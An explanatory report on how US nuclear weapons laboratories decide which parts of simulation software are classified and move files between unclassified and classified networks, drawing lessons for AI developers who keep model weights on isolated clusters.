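# Moving code and data between unclassified and classified computers at nuclear weapons laboratories, and the lessons for isolated AI clusters

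## The two sets of computers and the boundary between them

The United States has three nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. They design the country's warheads and judge whether the existing ones would still work. Until the early 1990s they could answer these questions by exploding a device underground. The country then stopped testing, and the laboratories turned to simulation for much of this work, according to Service to America Medals, an awards programme for federal employees that honoured the team behind Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer. The federal programme that pays for the work uses simulation to assess the "safety, security and reliability" of the stockpile, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). Every part of one coming warhead, the W87-1, will be newly made, and Lawrence Livermore National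 Laboratory (2026) expects to certify it without any nuclear explosive test.

*HPC Infrastructure Security* (Martinez, Connor and colleagues, 2020), a talk from Los Alamos, explains how such a simulation runs, using the example of a nuclear weapon used against an asteroid. The program divides an imaginary box into millions of small cubes, places a model of the asteroid inside, and assigns each of the supercomputer's processors a group of cubes. Time advances in short steps. At each step, a processor calculates what happens inside its own cubes. When a fragment of rock crosses into a neighbouring cube assigned to another processor, the first processor sends the second the fragment's position, density, temperature and velocity.

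Little in that recipe is specific to asteroids or warheads. Programmers can write and test much of the software without knowing the dimensions of any real weapon. They need the secret numbers only to run it on a real weapon. So the laboratories have a reason to keep two sets of computers. People without security clearances can help on the unclassified computers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's account instructions provide for users from partner universities, including MIT and Stanford, and for people who are not US citizens. A much smaller group runs the software on actual weapon data on the classified computers.

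Los Alamos, like Livermore, keeps the two sets of computers apart. Martinez and colleagues describe an open network there that users can reach from the internet for work with other institutions, and a "dark site" on restricted networks that can't be reached that way. A whole machine can also move from unclassified to classified work. El Capitan, which all three laboratories share, first did open science, including a tsunami warning system that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) counts among its achievements. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports that the laboratory then moved the machine to classified operations.

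### What counts as classified, and who may see it

The United States classifies information under two separate authorities. A presidential order covers defence and foreign relations in general, and information classified under it is called National Security Information. A statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covers nuclear matters, and information classified under it is called Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which implements the Act, defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". The definition also covers data on producing special nuclear material, which in practice means plutonium and enriched uranium, and on using that material to generate energy. It excludes data the government has since declassified or moved to another category.

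Restricted Data has two features that matter at the boundary. New information that fits the definition is classified from the start, before any official has looked at it, and stays classified until the head of the Department of Energy's classification office decides otherwise. The classification also has no expiry date, whereas National Security Information can lose its classification automatically after a set time or event.

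Each category has three levels. For Restricted Data, the rule defines them by the harm that disclosure could reasonably cause: "exceptionally grave damage" to national security for Top Secret, "serious damage" for Secret, and "undue risk to the common defense and security" for Confidential. Category and level are independent, so a full marking gives both. "Secret Restricted Data" matters most here because it is the highest classification allowed on Livermore's main classified computers.

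A person needs a clearance to see such material. The Department of Energy calls this an access authorization and grants two kinds, L and Q. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* equates the L with the clearance other agencies give for Secret material and the Q with the one they give for Top Secret. The exception is Secret Restricted Data, which requires a Q because the department considers Restricted Data more sensitive than National Security Information. A clearance makes a person eligible for access but does not entitle them to see all classified information (Department of Energy, 2022). The usual further condition is a need to know the particular information for one's work, as in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's parallel rule, *Access permitted under "Q" or "L" access authorization*.

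A derivative classifier decides whether a given file contains any Restricted Data. This is a trained person who works only in subjects where he or she has expertise. "Derivative" means that the classifier applies decisions others have already made, by comparing the file with an already marked source document or a Department of Energy classification guide, which lists specific facts and gives the category and level of each. Contractors run the laboratories and their employees may hold the role, so the classifier may well be a colleague of the person who made the file.

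A derivative classifier may not declassify anything without a separate delegation from the department. If no guide covers the information, the question goes to the department's classification office, and in the meantime everyone must protect the file as at least Secret Restricted Data. The classifier's approval also does not allow publication. An authorised federal official must review any document on a possibly classified subject before it is released to the public, so a file can properly move to an unclassified computer and still not be cleared for publication.

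Two unclassified facts may form a classified statement when combined in a particular way. The rule allows the classifier to classify a document for this reason, which it terms association. This makes the work hard to automate with a simple filter, because a search for forbidden words or numbers could pass every line of such a document.

Much unclassified material is also closed to the public. The government calls it Controlled Unclassified Information, a category that includes several kinds of file used in weapons computing. One is export-controlled software, which the law restricts from being transferred to foreigners, even inside a US laboratory in some cases. Berkeley Lab, a Department of Energy laboratory that does no weapons work, warns its staff that some of its supercomputers use technology that foreign nationals may not access without an export licence. Another kind is Unclassified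 Controlled Nuclear Information, which Berkeley Lab lists among the "sensitive subjects" for which non-citizens must go through a review before they start work. A physics program can therefore be export-controlled and unavailable to the public without containing any classified information. It may then be kept on the unclassified computers, under its own rules.

### Livermore's four networks

Livermore publishes more about its arrangements than the other two laboratories. It subdivides each side. The unclassified side, which it calls the Open Computing Facility, has a Collaboration Zone and a Restricted Zone. The classified side has the Secure Computing Facility, for Restricted Data, and a smaller network called iSNSI, for National Security Information at the Secret level.

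| Network | Side | What it may hold | How users get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration Zone | Unclassified | Export-controlled files and most other controlled unclassified information | From the internet, with a token that generates one-time passwords |
| Restricted Zone | Unclassified | The same, plus controlled nuclear and naval propulsion information | From outside, only through a virtual private network and with a separate token |
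| Secure Computing Facility | Classified | Up to Secret Restricted Data | With a Q clearance and an approved classified account |
| iSNSI | Classified | Secret National Security Information | With separate approvals for this network |

The Restricted Zone's name can mislead newcomers, because the zone is not allowed to hold Restricted Data or anything else classified. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's guide to the zones states this ban for both unclassified zones and describes the Secure Computing Facility as "physically isolated" from them.

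Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory created the two unclassified zones because it could not combine easier outside access with the extra security controls that restricted files needed on one network. In a bulletin to users, the laboratory announced that it was making outside access easier, including for citizens of countries that the government treats as sensitive, and moving work on restricted files to a separate zone. Most machines stayed in the Collaboration Zone.

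According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones*, a user on a Restricted Zone machine may log in to the Collaboration Zone, but nobody may log in to the Restricted Zone from the Collaboration Zone. The zones share one directory of application software. Restricted Zone machines can write to it, while Collaboration Zone machines can only read and run what is there, so an outside collaborator cannot use the directory to alter a program that people in the more sensitive zone rely on. This gives a small protection against tampering but weakens secrecy somewhat, since a careless user in the Restricted Zone could write a sensitive file where collaborators can read it.

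Users cannot log in across the boundary between the unclassified zones and the classified networks. They hold separate accounts on each side, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Quick Start Guide* to file transfer says their PINs should differ too. Only files cross, through a dedicated system called the File Interchange Service (FIS).

### Air gaps and one-way links

An air gap is the absence of any electronic connection between two networks, so a person has to carry data across. In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's older transfer method, operators copy the waiting files to tape on one side, walk the tape over and load it on the other. According to the laboratory's manual for FIS, this keeps the open and secure systems separate while files move between them. Because someone must deliberately make each transfer, an air gap slows transfers and gives the laboratory a point at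 which to check them, but it does not stop a bad or secret file from crossing.

A one-way link is an electronic connection that can carry data in only one direction. Usually, an optical fibre connects a light source on the sending side to a light detector on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source on that fibre, so even hostile software running there cannot send anything back. Livermore uses a one-way link to bring files from the unclassified zones into both of its classified networks.

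Ordinary file transfer depends on replies, in which the receiving computer confirms what has arrived and requests again what has not. Livermore's one-way link has no return path, so users get no notice when a file has crossed and have to log in on the classified side to check. Users who send files by tape get an e-mail notice.

"Physically isolated" is too strong a description of the Secure Computing Facility, because a wire or fibre runs into it from the unclassified side. The isolation is complete only for data leaving the facility, for which tape is the sole method in the manual.

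### Two risks, and rules built mainly for one

Every release, meaning every movement of a file out of the classified side, risks disclosing a secret. Nobody can recall a weapon design once a foreign government has a copy. A secret can also get out without a transfer if someone does classified work on a computer not approved for it. In September 2025 the Department of Energy told the contractor that runs the Nevada National Security Sites that it would investigate the handling of classified information on unapproved computers at a laboratory in Santa Barbara. The department's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025) concerns potential violations and contains no finding.

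Importing a file into the classified computers carries a different risk from exporting one. The file may contain malicious software or incorrect data. A corrupted table of material properties could spoil a long series of calculations before anyone noticed. Martinez and colleagues list the scientific accuracy of data among the security concerns at Los Alamos, and point out that some data sets take months of computer runs and would be costly to produce again. Computer security specialists call this concern integrity, and they call the concern about exports leaking secrets confidentiality.

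Livermore's rules are stricter for moving files out of the secure network than into it. Any user can get permission to import files, and the FIS manual makes that user responsible for guarding against viruses and ensuring that the file is a faithful copy. A division or department head must approve a user's permission to release files, and a derivative classifier still inspects what goes out. The manual attributes the difference to an "asymmetric need to verify that only unclassified content moves" from the secure network to the open one.

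This arrangement is sensible if disclosure is the main fear. Moving an unclassified file to a better-guarded computer discloses nothing. A malicious program that came in with the file would have trouble sending classified data out, because the one-way link carries no replies and a reviewer checks the outward tape. The program would have to hide the data in a file that the reviewer approves, or rely on an insider to carry it out. The strict outward rule therefore provides some of the protection that an inward check would.

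But that reasoning applies only to theft. A program can quietly falsify results or erase files without sending any data out, and an honest mistake can do the same damage. The classified networks may well have defences against malicious software that Livermore does not describe publicly. At the boundary, the published rules make the person who sends the file mostly responsible for ensuring that the import is safe.

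AI companies have begun to face a version of the same problem. An AI model's abilities come from its weights, the numbers (often many billions) learned in training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

A company that feared such theft could keep its weights on an isolated cluster, have its engineers write the training code on ordinary computers outside, and import the code when it was ready. The weapons laboratories have worked in roughly this way for decades, with physics code in place of training code and weapon data in place of weights. Their rules for moving data out look more likely to suit an AI cluster than their rules for bringing code in, since the laboratories and the company both want to keep a secret inside. Imported training code would run beside the weights and could change them, so for an AI developer the risk from imports may be as great as the risk of leaks.

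## Which parts of a weapons simulation are classified

A laboratory can write its physics software on unclassified computers only if the software itself contains nothing classified. Some weapons software does, and the best public evidence of which parts are classified comes from a criminal case. In 1999 a federal grand jury indicted Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, for allegedly copying classified files to an unclassified network and to portable tapes. The indictment, *United States of America vs. Wen Ho Lee*, filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, contains a glossary of weapons computing and describes 19 archives of files and one later tape, with a classification for each.

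### Source code, input deck, physics data files and output

The source code is the human-readable program that calculates the physics. Programmers at Los Alamos usually write it in a high-level language, which other software translates into machine instructions. A weapon code contains several "physics packages", each of which handles one process, such as the burning of the high explosive, the flow of material under pressure (hydrodynamics), the movement of neutrons or the fusion reaction. Anyone who reads the source code learns which processes the designers calculate, which approximations they trust, and any numbers they have typed into the program.

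The input deck specifies the object to simulate. For a weapon, it typically contains the exact dimensions before detonation, the materials, and their initial state, so it directly reveals the design. Attorney General Reno and FBI Director Freeh (2000) called the information in Lee's input decks "electronic blueprints" in *Nuclear Weapons Restricted Data Downloaded by Dr. Lee onto Portable Tapes*.

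Physics data files are tables of how materials behave. An equation of state gives a material's pressure and energy at each temperature and density. An opacity table gives the likelihood that the material will absorb radiation at each temperature and density. A neutron cross section gives the likelihood that the material will interact with a neutron of a given energy. A table that never mentions a weapon may still contain measurements from nuclear tests, and the range of materials and conditions it covers may show what the designers care about.

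The glossary has no entry for output, though some of the archives contain it, including images from simulations. Output can reveal any of the other parts. For example, an image of the first time step shows the shape described in the input deck. *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018) counts computer input, programs and output as documents, so a derivative classifier there can review each part separately and reach a different answer for each.

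### What the federal rule presumes

The federal rule on nuclear classification does not include software in its long list of subjects. The Code of Federal Regulations distinguishes information, meaning facts, data or knowledge, from matter, meaning the paper or file that carries it. A file is classified matter if it "contains or reveals" classified information. The classifier therefore has to consider what facts a reader could learn from each part of a simulation.

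Officials deciding whether new facts are classified start from two lists of presumptions. The subjects presumed unclassified include mathematics, chemistry, engineering, theoretical and experimental physics, the general effects of nuclear weapons, and the physical and chemical properties of uranium and plutonium at standard temperature and pressure. The subjects presumed to be Restricted Data include detailed designs of nuclear explosives, even retired ones, and material properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if they are "principally useful only for design and analysis of nuclear weapons".

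Under these lists, a program that solves published equations counts as mathematics and physics, and an input deck for a real warhead counts as a detailed design. Physics data files are harder to place because they can be open or classified. Data on plutonium at room temperature is on the open list, while data on plutonium as an explosion compresses it probably is not. For tables between these two cases, someone must judge whether they are mainly useful to weapon designers or also to people who study stars or fusion energy. One of Lee's archives held equation-of-state and opacity tables, with classified and unclassified examples of each.

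The presumptions hold "generally", which the rule defines as usually but not in every case. The head of the Department of Energy's classification office starts from them when deciding whether to classify new information, then considers whether knowledgeable people already know the fact, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group obtain a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public or the economy. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the head must not classify the information, which softens the rule that new weapon information is classified from the start.

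One practical reason for leaving basic science open is that secrecy does little to protect it. In the mid-1990s the Department of Energy asked a group of experts to review its whole classification policy. The resulting *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) sorts information by how well secrecy can protect it. An adversary cannot work out a military plan from first principles and has to steal it. Any skilled investigator can discover a law of nature, so hiding it gains only time, and hiding it after publication gains very little. Techniques fall in between, because several methods may reach the same goal and an adversary may or may not find one of them.

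Results from nuclear explosions are also facts of nature, but few investigators can repeat the experiments. The group concluded that such results may stay protectable for a long time. It wanted especially close protection for information on how designers use test data to validate their models. A weapon code mixes open science with protected technique. The equations come from textbooks, but the choice of approximations and the corrections may come from decades of tests.

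### The files in the Lee indictment

The indictment's file descriptions show how the government applied these distinctions to actual software. In them, a primary is the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon, in which chemical explosives and nuclear material start the reaction, and yield is the energy an explosion releases. The grand jury replaced the names of the programs with letters.

| What the file or archive held | Classification |
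|---|---|
| Code C, a tool that compares test results with predictions | Unclassified, but stored in a Secret archive |
| Code H, usable for studying the implosion of a primary | Confidential Restricted Data |
| Code G, for testing the transport of high-energy radiation, with a library of unclassified routines | Secret Restricted Data |
| Code K, which calculates the yield of a primary | Secret Restricted Data |
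| 25 files: 22 unclassified, 3 Confidential images from simulations of a primary | Confidential Restricted Data |
| 55 files: 42 unclassified, 13 Confidential files on a class of primaries | Confidential Restricted Data |
| 12 files: 10 unclassified, one Confidential input deck, one Secret description of a class of primaries | Secret Restricted Data |

Code C is the clearest example in the Lee case of a program that could be kept on an unclassified computer even though its input data could not. The government treated its complete source code as unclassified although the program was for analysing bomb tests, which shows that a weapons purpose does not by itself make a program classified. But a tape that Lee allegedly made in 1997 held a Code C input file containing experimental data and simulation results for a specific modern primary, and the tape as a whole was Secret.

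Public descriptions of the case obscured this difference. Reno and Freeh listed source codes among the information that the Department of Energy had classified, and said that some of it was used for "comparing bomb test results with predicted results". The indictment describes the unclassified Code C in almost the same words. Reno and Freeh may also have had other programs in mind, but a reader of their list would have concluded that all such software was classified.

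The classified information in Code K is in the program itself. According to the indictment in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, the code contains "normalization factors to actual experimentally tested weapons systems". A normalisation factor is a number by which programmers multiply a calculated result to make it agree with a measurement. If a program calculates 8 units of some quantity and an experiment measured 10, the programmers enter a factor of 1.25. Anyone who later runs the program on the same case can multiply the calculated 8 by 1.25 to recover the measurement. A short list of such factors can therefore contain the results of many tests, in a form that looks like ordinary program text.

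The grand jury did not explain why Code H was only Confidential while Codes G and K were Secret. An archive's level also cannot always be traced to the program in it. One Secret archive held a version of a design code for desktop workstations that lacked some of the physics of the supercomputer version. The same archive contained input decks for Secret test problems, which alone would have been enough to make it Secret, so its level does not show whether removing physics from a code makes it less secret.

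The last three archives in the table held 92 files, of which 74 (about 80 per cent) were unclassified. According to the 1997 review group, the Department of Energy generally classified a whole document at the level of its most sensitive content. On that principle, three images were enough to classify an archive of 25 files. Someone who checked such an archive by opening a few files at random could easily miss all the classified ones.

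All these classification levels come from a government document written to support criminal charges. They are good evidence of how officials classified weapons software in 1999, but they do not show what today's guides require, since the guides officials use to decide individual cases are mostly not public.

### Secrets that arise when facts are combined

Facts that are unclassified individually can also become classified in combination. Besides association, the rule recognises a second way this can happen, called compilation.

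In a made-up example of association, the wall thickness of a toy rocket called the Kestrel is secret. One file contains the sentence "Case 7 has a wall thickness of 4 millimetres." Another contains "Case 7 is the Kestrel." Neither file reveals the secret alone, but a person who has both can work it out. A derivative classifier may classify a document that contains both statements. If each paragraph of the document is marked separately, both statements must carry the classification of the combination.

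The Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a booklet that helps officials in other agencies recognise nuclear information, gives the example of a missile. The missile's presence is not classified, but in some contexts it implies the presence of its warhead, which usually is. The booklet describes such implications as often subtle and leaves it to the department's trained staff to assess them. It also lists "equation of state" as a term that may point to classified information, but only in the context of weapon design, use or testing.

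Compilation involves a large number of pieces, often similar, whose selection, arrangement or completeness adds information that no single piece contains. Suppose engineers test the Kestrel's fins at 500 combinations of speed and angle, and any one result is harmless. The full set is secret because it shows every condition in which the fins break.

The two also differ in who may decide. A derivative classifier may classify a compilation only if a classification guide has a topic that covers it. Otherwise the director of the classification office makes the decision on Restricted Data. Nobody may mark individual paragraphs in a document classified this way, because the paragraphs are not secret on their own. Sinkula adds that the document must carry a notice forbidding classifiers to use it as a source for later decisions. A large software library could in principle raise the same difficulty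 if every routine in it were published and only the selection of routines showed how to simulate a weapon.

Los Alamos forbids anyone to subdivide classified information into components that are all unclassified, a rule Sinkula calls the Keystone Principle. A laboratory therefore cannot cut a secret into harmless pieces and store them on unclassified computers. The Kestrel's engineers, for example, could not take a file that gives the rocket's wall thickness, split it into the two statements about Case 7, and send both to the unclassified side.

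Writers may move all of a report's classified information into a separate document, which the rule calls a classified addendum. The rule recommends an addendum when it is important to make as much as possible available to the public or to make a document easier to handle. If a wall thickness is classified, for example, the main report refers readers to the addendum for it, and people without clearances can read the main report. Software can follow the same pattern. The program reads the wall thickness from a file, and the file with the real value exists only on the classified side.

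### One program, step by step

Suppose a team at a weapons laboratory writes a general program for fluid flow, working from textbooks, and tests it on an unclassified stand-in problem such as water in a pipe. The equations and methods fall under the presumption that mathematics and physics are unclassified. Anyone who produces a document in a potentially classified subject must take it to a derivative classifier, so the programmers first decide whether their subject is potentially classified. They may reasonably conclude that water in a pipe is not. If they are unsure, they ask the classifier.

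The team then adds a constant that controls how fast two fluids mix, and adjusts it until the calculation agrees with an experiment. The code's classification doesn't change if the experiment was a published one with water and oil. But if it was a nuclear test, the constant may reveal a classified result, and the source code may have become Restricted Data because of that one number. Nobody can tell from the number which experiment was used, so the classifier has to find out where it came from, and the programmer may be the only source.

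Until the new version is reviewed, the team must protect it at the highest classification level it might have and mark it as a working paper. A derivative classifier must review a working paper that contains Restricted Data when it leaves the group that produced it, when the group files it permanently, or when the group keeps it for more than 180 days after creating or last changing it. A group that keeps changing its program could therefore go a long time before the 180-day limit forced a review.

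The classifier looks for a guide that covers the constant. If neither the classifier nor the agency's responsible official can find one, the Code of Federal Regulations gives the director of the classification office 30 days to determine whether existing guidance already classifies the information. If it does not, the director must report a decision within 90 days of receiving the file, which is a long wait for programmers who change their code every week.

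The classifier can't avoid the problem by marking everything Secret, either. Sinkula counts marking a Confidential document Secret as misclassification. Punishment for an honest mistake is rare, but Los Alamos will cancel the authority of a classifier who is grossly careless.

Next, a user with the right clearance wants to simulate a real weapon and supplies its dimensions. These are almost certainly Restricted Data, and a derivative classifier should easily find a guide that lists them as such. If the user puts them in a separate input deck, the deck becomes classified but the source code's classification doesn't change. If a programmer types them into the source code as default values, the program becomes classified as well. Deleting them later does not fully undo the mistake, because programmers commonly use version-control software, which would keep the dimensions in the program's history.

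Finally, the program runs and produces a plot, whose classification depends on what it contains or reveals. A cross-section of the weapon with a scale along the edge would show the dimensions, but a curve of some average quantity over time might reveal nothing, even though it came from a classified input deck. Sinkula tells classifiers to consider how people use an item, what they could infer from it in context, and whether it could form a classified association with other unclassified information. The last is the hardest to check, because an unlabelled curve may be harmless until somebody publishes the scale in another paper, and the classifier has to think of that paper when reviewing the curve.

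### When the code itself is the secret

Separating code from secrets works for a program like the one at the start of this example, which never contained any secrets to remove. Its physics is public, its constants come from public experiments, and it reads all weapon-specific data from files that stay on the classified side.

Separating code from data fails for a program like Code K, whose text contains test results. A laboratory might keep part of such a program unclassified by moving the factors into a classified data file, as with an addendum, but only if the remaining code revealed nothing about the tests. If programmers had chosen an approximation because a nuclear test showed that a simpler one failed, the approximation would reveal what they learned, and they could not move it to a data file without removing code the program needs.

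A complete weapon design code is a more serious problem, because an adversary would value it for what it can do. The Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026) describes Sigma 18, one of several extra need-to-know restrictions on weapon information. It covered information that would help a country or group build a credible weapon from a proven American design with little or no testing. This included complete designs of weapon stages. It also included weapon design codes, with or without an input deck, and extended to one-dimensional codes that combined hydrodynamics, radiation transport and nuclear burn. The department abolished Sigma 18 in August 2026, which removed an extra restriction on access but did not declassify the codes.

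It makes sense to guard the codes in this way even when they don't contain any weapon's dimensions. An American input deck alone would give a foreign designer one design, but an accurate code would let the designer try many designs on a computer and discard the ones that fail, as the United States once did with nuclear tests. The 1997 review group wanted close protection for information that confirms the technical merits of different approaches to building a weapon. Anyone able to run a validated design code can use it to produce such information on demand.

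The parts of such a code may still be unclassified on their own. A routine that manages memory or solves a standard equation is ordinary software, and Code G used a library of unclassified routines to read its physics data files. A laboratory can develop such components in the open, as long as they do not reveal too much in combination. Under the Keystone Principle, it cannot split a finished secret code into harmless-looking pieces. Programmers who want to work on the unclassified side therefore need to decide where the classified information will go before they write the program, while they can still choose the boundary between code and data.

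## Bringing files into the classified network

After testing a fluid-flow program on water in a pipe, programmers must move it to the classified network to simulate a weapon, because the weapon's input deck has to stay there. At Livermore, they use the File Interchange Service (FIS), which the laboratory's manual describes in enough detail to trace a hypothetical package, flow-2.1, from one network to the other. The package is a folder containing source code, a build script, and tables of published material data.

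### Getting permission to import

A programmer who wants an FIS account must already have an account and password on at least one unclassified machine and one classified machine, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The need for a classified account excludes most outside collaborators. A student at a partner university may write half of flow-2.1, but a cleared colleague has to send it through FIS and retrieve it on the classified network.

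The application form, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS)* (2025), has spaces for the applicant's clearance level, a contact in the programme the work is for, and an approved plan for access to classified systems. The applicant ticks one service, either import to or release from one of the two classified networks. Anyone who ticks an import box skips the section on classification review and goes straight to the signature of a computer coordinator.

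The import form has no question about the files to be imported, whereas applicants for release must specify the kinds of files they will move. A coordinator who signs an import form is therefore approving a person. That approval does not expire, but release accounts lapse unless their holders renew them every year. One signature can cover years of imports, including software written after the coordinator signed. The form records an expiry date for the applicant's access plan, which may end some import accounts in practice, though the manual does not describe this.

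Every FIS user may import files to the Secure Computing Facility, the network for Restricted Data, even those who opened an account to release files. Only users approved for iSNSI, the smaller classified network, may import files there. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also bars transfers from iSNSI to the Secure Computing Facility, so a programmer who needs flow-2.1 on both networks would have to send it twice from the unclassified side.

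### From the TO directory to the FROM directory

FIS has four servers, one in each of Livermore's networks. Each user has a private work space on them with two directories, TO and FROM. A file the user puts in TO on the unclassified side appears in FROM on the classified side.

FIS cannot process a directory, so the programmer first packs the flow-2.1 folder into a single archive file with tar, a standard Unix tool. The archive also preserves the names of the files inside it, because FIS changes only the name of the archive and leaves its contents alone. FIS keeps letters, digits and internal dots in the name of any file it moves and replaces everything else with an underscore, so flow-2.1.tar would arrive as flow_2.1.tar. A file called .settings, sent outside an archive, would arrive as _settings, and a program that looked for it under the old name would fail.

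Next, the programmer connects to the FIS server from an on-site computer. The server rejects direct connections from anywhere else, even through the laboratory's virtual private network, so someone working from home has to log in to an on-site machine and connect from there. The server also rejects any computer whose network address is not properly registered. Users can copy files to and from the server but cannot open a login session on it, which keeps them from running their own programs on the machine at the boundary.

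Programmers with access only to the Collaboration Zone use the server there. Anyone with access to the Restricted Zone must use that zone's server, even if they also work in the Collaboration Zone. Nobody may have an account on both servers.

After the programmer copies the archive into TO, the rest is automatic. FIS checks the TO directories at intervals, gathers any new files into a batch, and queues it within 5 minutes. Batches cross the one-way link in the order they were formed, but the files within a batch may cross in any order. If the programmer had sent the source code and the material tables separately, one could have arrived well before the other. Files typically arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, but large files take longer, as do files queued behind other people's large files.

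The programmer gets no notice when an archive arrives by this route, and has to log in on the classified side and look in FROM. If the archive isn't there, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's quick-start guide advises waiting a few more minutes and refreshing the display, repeating as necessary. An older Livermore bulletin told users to phone the help line if a file had not appeared after 15 minutes. When the archive arrives, the programmer copies it to a classified machine, unpacks it and builds the program. FIS deletes anything left in FROM after several days.

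The fast route has a capacity of 1 terabyte. The manual sets no maximum for a single file, but warns that disk space and the time needed for checksums impose a practical limit. The older bulletin limited each file to 10 gigabytes and asked users to submit no more than 20 gigabytes at a time. Source code rarely comes near even those limits, but the data that goes with it can. A very large file may take longer than the usual 10 to 15 minutes. Moving a full terabyte in 15 minutes would require a link speed of about 9 gigabits per second, and the manual doesn't give the speed of Livermore's link.

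### Imports by tape

Livermore keeps the tape system mainly for releases, but users can also import files by tape. The procedure starts the same way, with a file in a TO directory. FIS then moves the file to a central collection area, which the computer centre's operators watch. They decide when to write a tape based on how long the files have waited and how much has built up, then carry the tape to the server on the classified side.

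| | One-way link | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Import only | Import and release |
| Time for an import | Typically 10 to 15 minutes | Generally within 4 hours |
| Capacity | 1 terabyte | 3 terabytes |
| Who moves the files | Nobody; the transfer is automatic | Computer operators |
| Notice of arrival | None | E-mail on the unclassified side |
| Recommended use for imports | Normal route | Very large, one-time transfers |

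Tape used to be the default way to import files. In the older bulletin, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced that the server name "fis" would now connect users to the one-way link instead of the tape system. The laboratory discouraged further tape imports and warned that they were done only during normal working hours, so a file submitted for tape import on a Friday evening would presumably have waited until Monday.

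After the change, most imports no longer went through a human operator. This probably weakened security only slightly, since an operator who copies a batch of archives to tape learns little about their contents. But the operators could hold a tape back if somebody raised an alarm within the hour. On the fast route, a harmful file can reach the classified network in ten minutes, and its sender may be the only person who knows it has crossed.

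### What gets checked on the way in

Most of the controls on transferring flow-2.1 apply to the sender. The programmer has a clearance, an access plan, a coordinator's signature, a PIN and a token, and is using a registered computer on the laboratory's site. These controls make it hard for an outsider to send anything through FIS, but they don't show whether flow-2.1 is safe to run.

The manual leaves that to the user, who is also responsible for sending a faithful copy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory does not describe a virus scan in FIS, a list of approved software, or a second person who looks at an import. In the manual, "scanned" means that FIS looks through the TO directories for new files.

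Sending a faithful copy is the easier of the two duties. A checksum is a short number that a program computes from the whole contents of a file. If a single character changes, the checksum almost certainly changes too. The programmer can compute one for flow-2.1 before sending it, write the number down, and compute it again on the classified side. If the two match, the archive arrived intact. FIS evidently computes checksums too, since the manual lists the time they take among the limits on file size, but the manual doesn't describe what FIS compares them with.

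Sending the checksum in a second file alongside the archive is more convenient but weaker. It still catches accidental damage, but an intruder who could replace the archive in the TO directory could also replace the checksum file. The intruder would first need control of the programmer's account. FIS accepts a stored login key from the laboratory's own computing clusters in place of a typed code, so malicious software on such a cluster might be able to deposit a file in the programmer's name. The programmer would still have to collect and run the file, but would quite likely do so if it had the expected name and arrived at the expected time.

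Safety is harder because the package may already contain malicious code before anyone computes a checksum. Suppose flow-2.1 uses a free library from the internet to read its material tables, and someone has added a few malicious lines to the library. The programmer packs the library with everything else, and the checksums match at every stage because the compromised program was copied exactly. A virus scanner mostly looks for known malicious code, so it could easily miss lines written for this one purpose. When the programmer runs flow-2.1 to simulate a real weapon, the library will usually run with the programmer's permissions, including permission to read the input deck and write the results.

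Some programmers surely reduce this risk by reading every line or by accepting only libraries that colleagues have examined. But the FIS rules require neither precaution, and large programs are too long for one person to read carefully before each import. Livermore relies on cleared staff being trustworthy. That makes sense as a defence against people who would send a harmful file on purpose, but a security clearance is poor evidence that its holder would notice a tampered library.

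Livermore may have other defences that its user manual leaves out because an attacker could use a description of them to design a file that gets past them. Software on the receiving side may scan every archive when the user unpacks it, and individual weapons programs may have their own rules about which version of a code a designer can use. Livermore's transfer service leaves the checking to the sender, but Los Alamos and Sandia may not.

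### OpenAI's weights on the Venado supercomputer

In 2025 Los Alamos took in an AI model, which is much harder to inspect than a physics program. On 30 January, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on a supercomputer called Venado. The models would come from OpenAI's o-series, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with researchers from Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* named Microsoft as a partner and said the model would be o1 or another in the series, and Los Alamos ended up with o3.

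In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. This account comes from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which the journalist Joshua Keating (2026) wrote after visiting the laboratory in January 2026.

The locks and guards protected o3's weights from theft in transit. In an ordinary import at Livermore, the file is unclassified and all the secrets are at the destination, but here the sender also had a secret to protect. Otherwise, the delivery was much like an import by tape, with people carrying storage media to the machine. Livermore still recommends tape for large, one-time transfers like this one. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but the weights of large models commonly fill hundreds of gigabytes or more.

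#### When the machine moved

Accounts differ on when Venado joined the classified network. Vox puts the move in August 2025, after researchers had used the system for a wide range of science. Los Alamos National Laboratory's own statements suggest an earlier date. Its article *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science*, dated 15 May 2025, describes the machine's new work "as it moves to a classified network" and quotes Mark Chadwick, an associate director of the laboratory, as saying that "this move happened quickly" because of the pace of innovation in AI. The laboratory had published the same passage by 8 May.

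The best evidence that Venado moved to the classified network before August is Mielke and Keith's *Laboratory update* (2025), a set of slides that the two Los Alamos officials prepared for a committee of the New Mexico legislature. The slides, dated 29 July, list among the laboratory's highlights that it had moved Venado to its classified network and was using OpenAI's algorithms on it. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 "after moving to a classified network earlier this year". The National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, gave the same timing that day in *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025).

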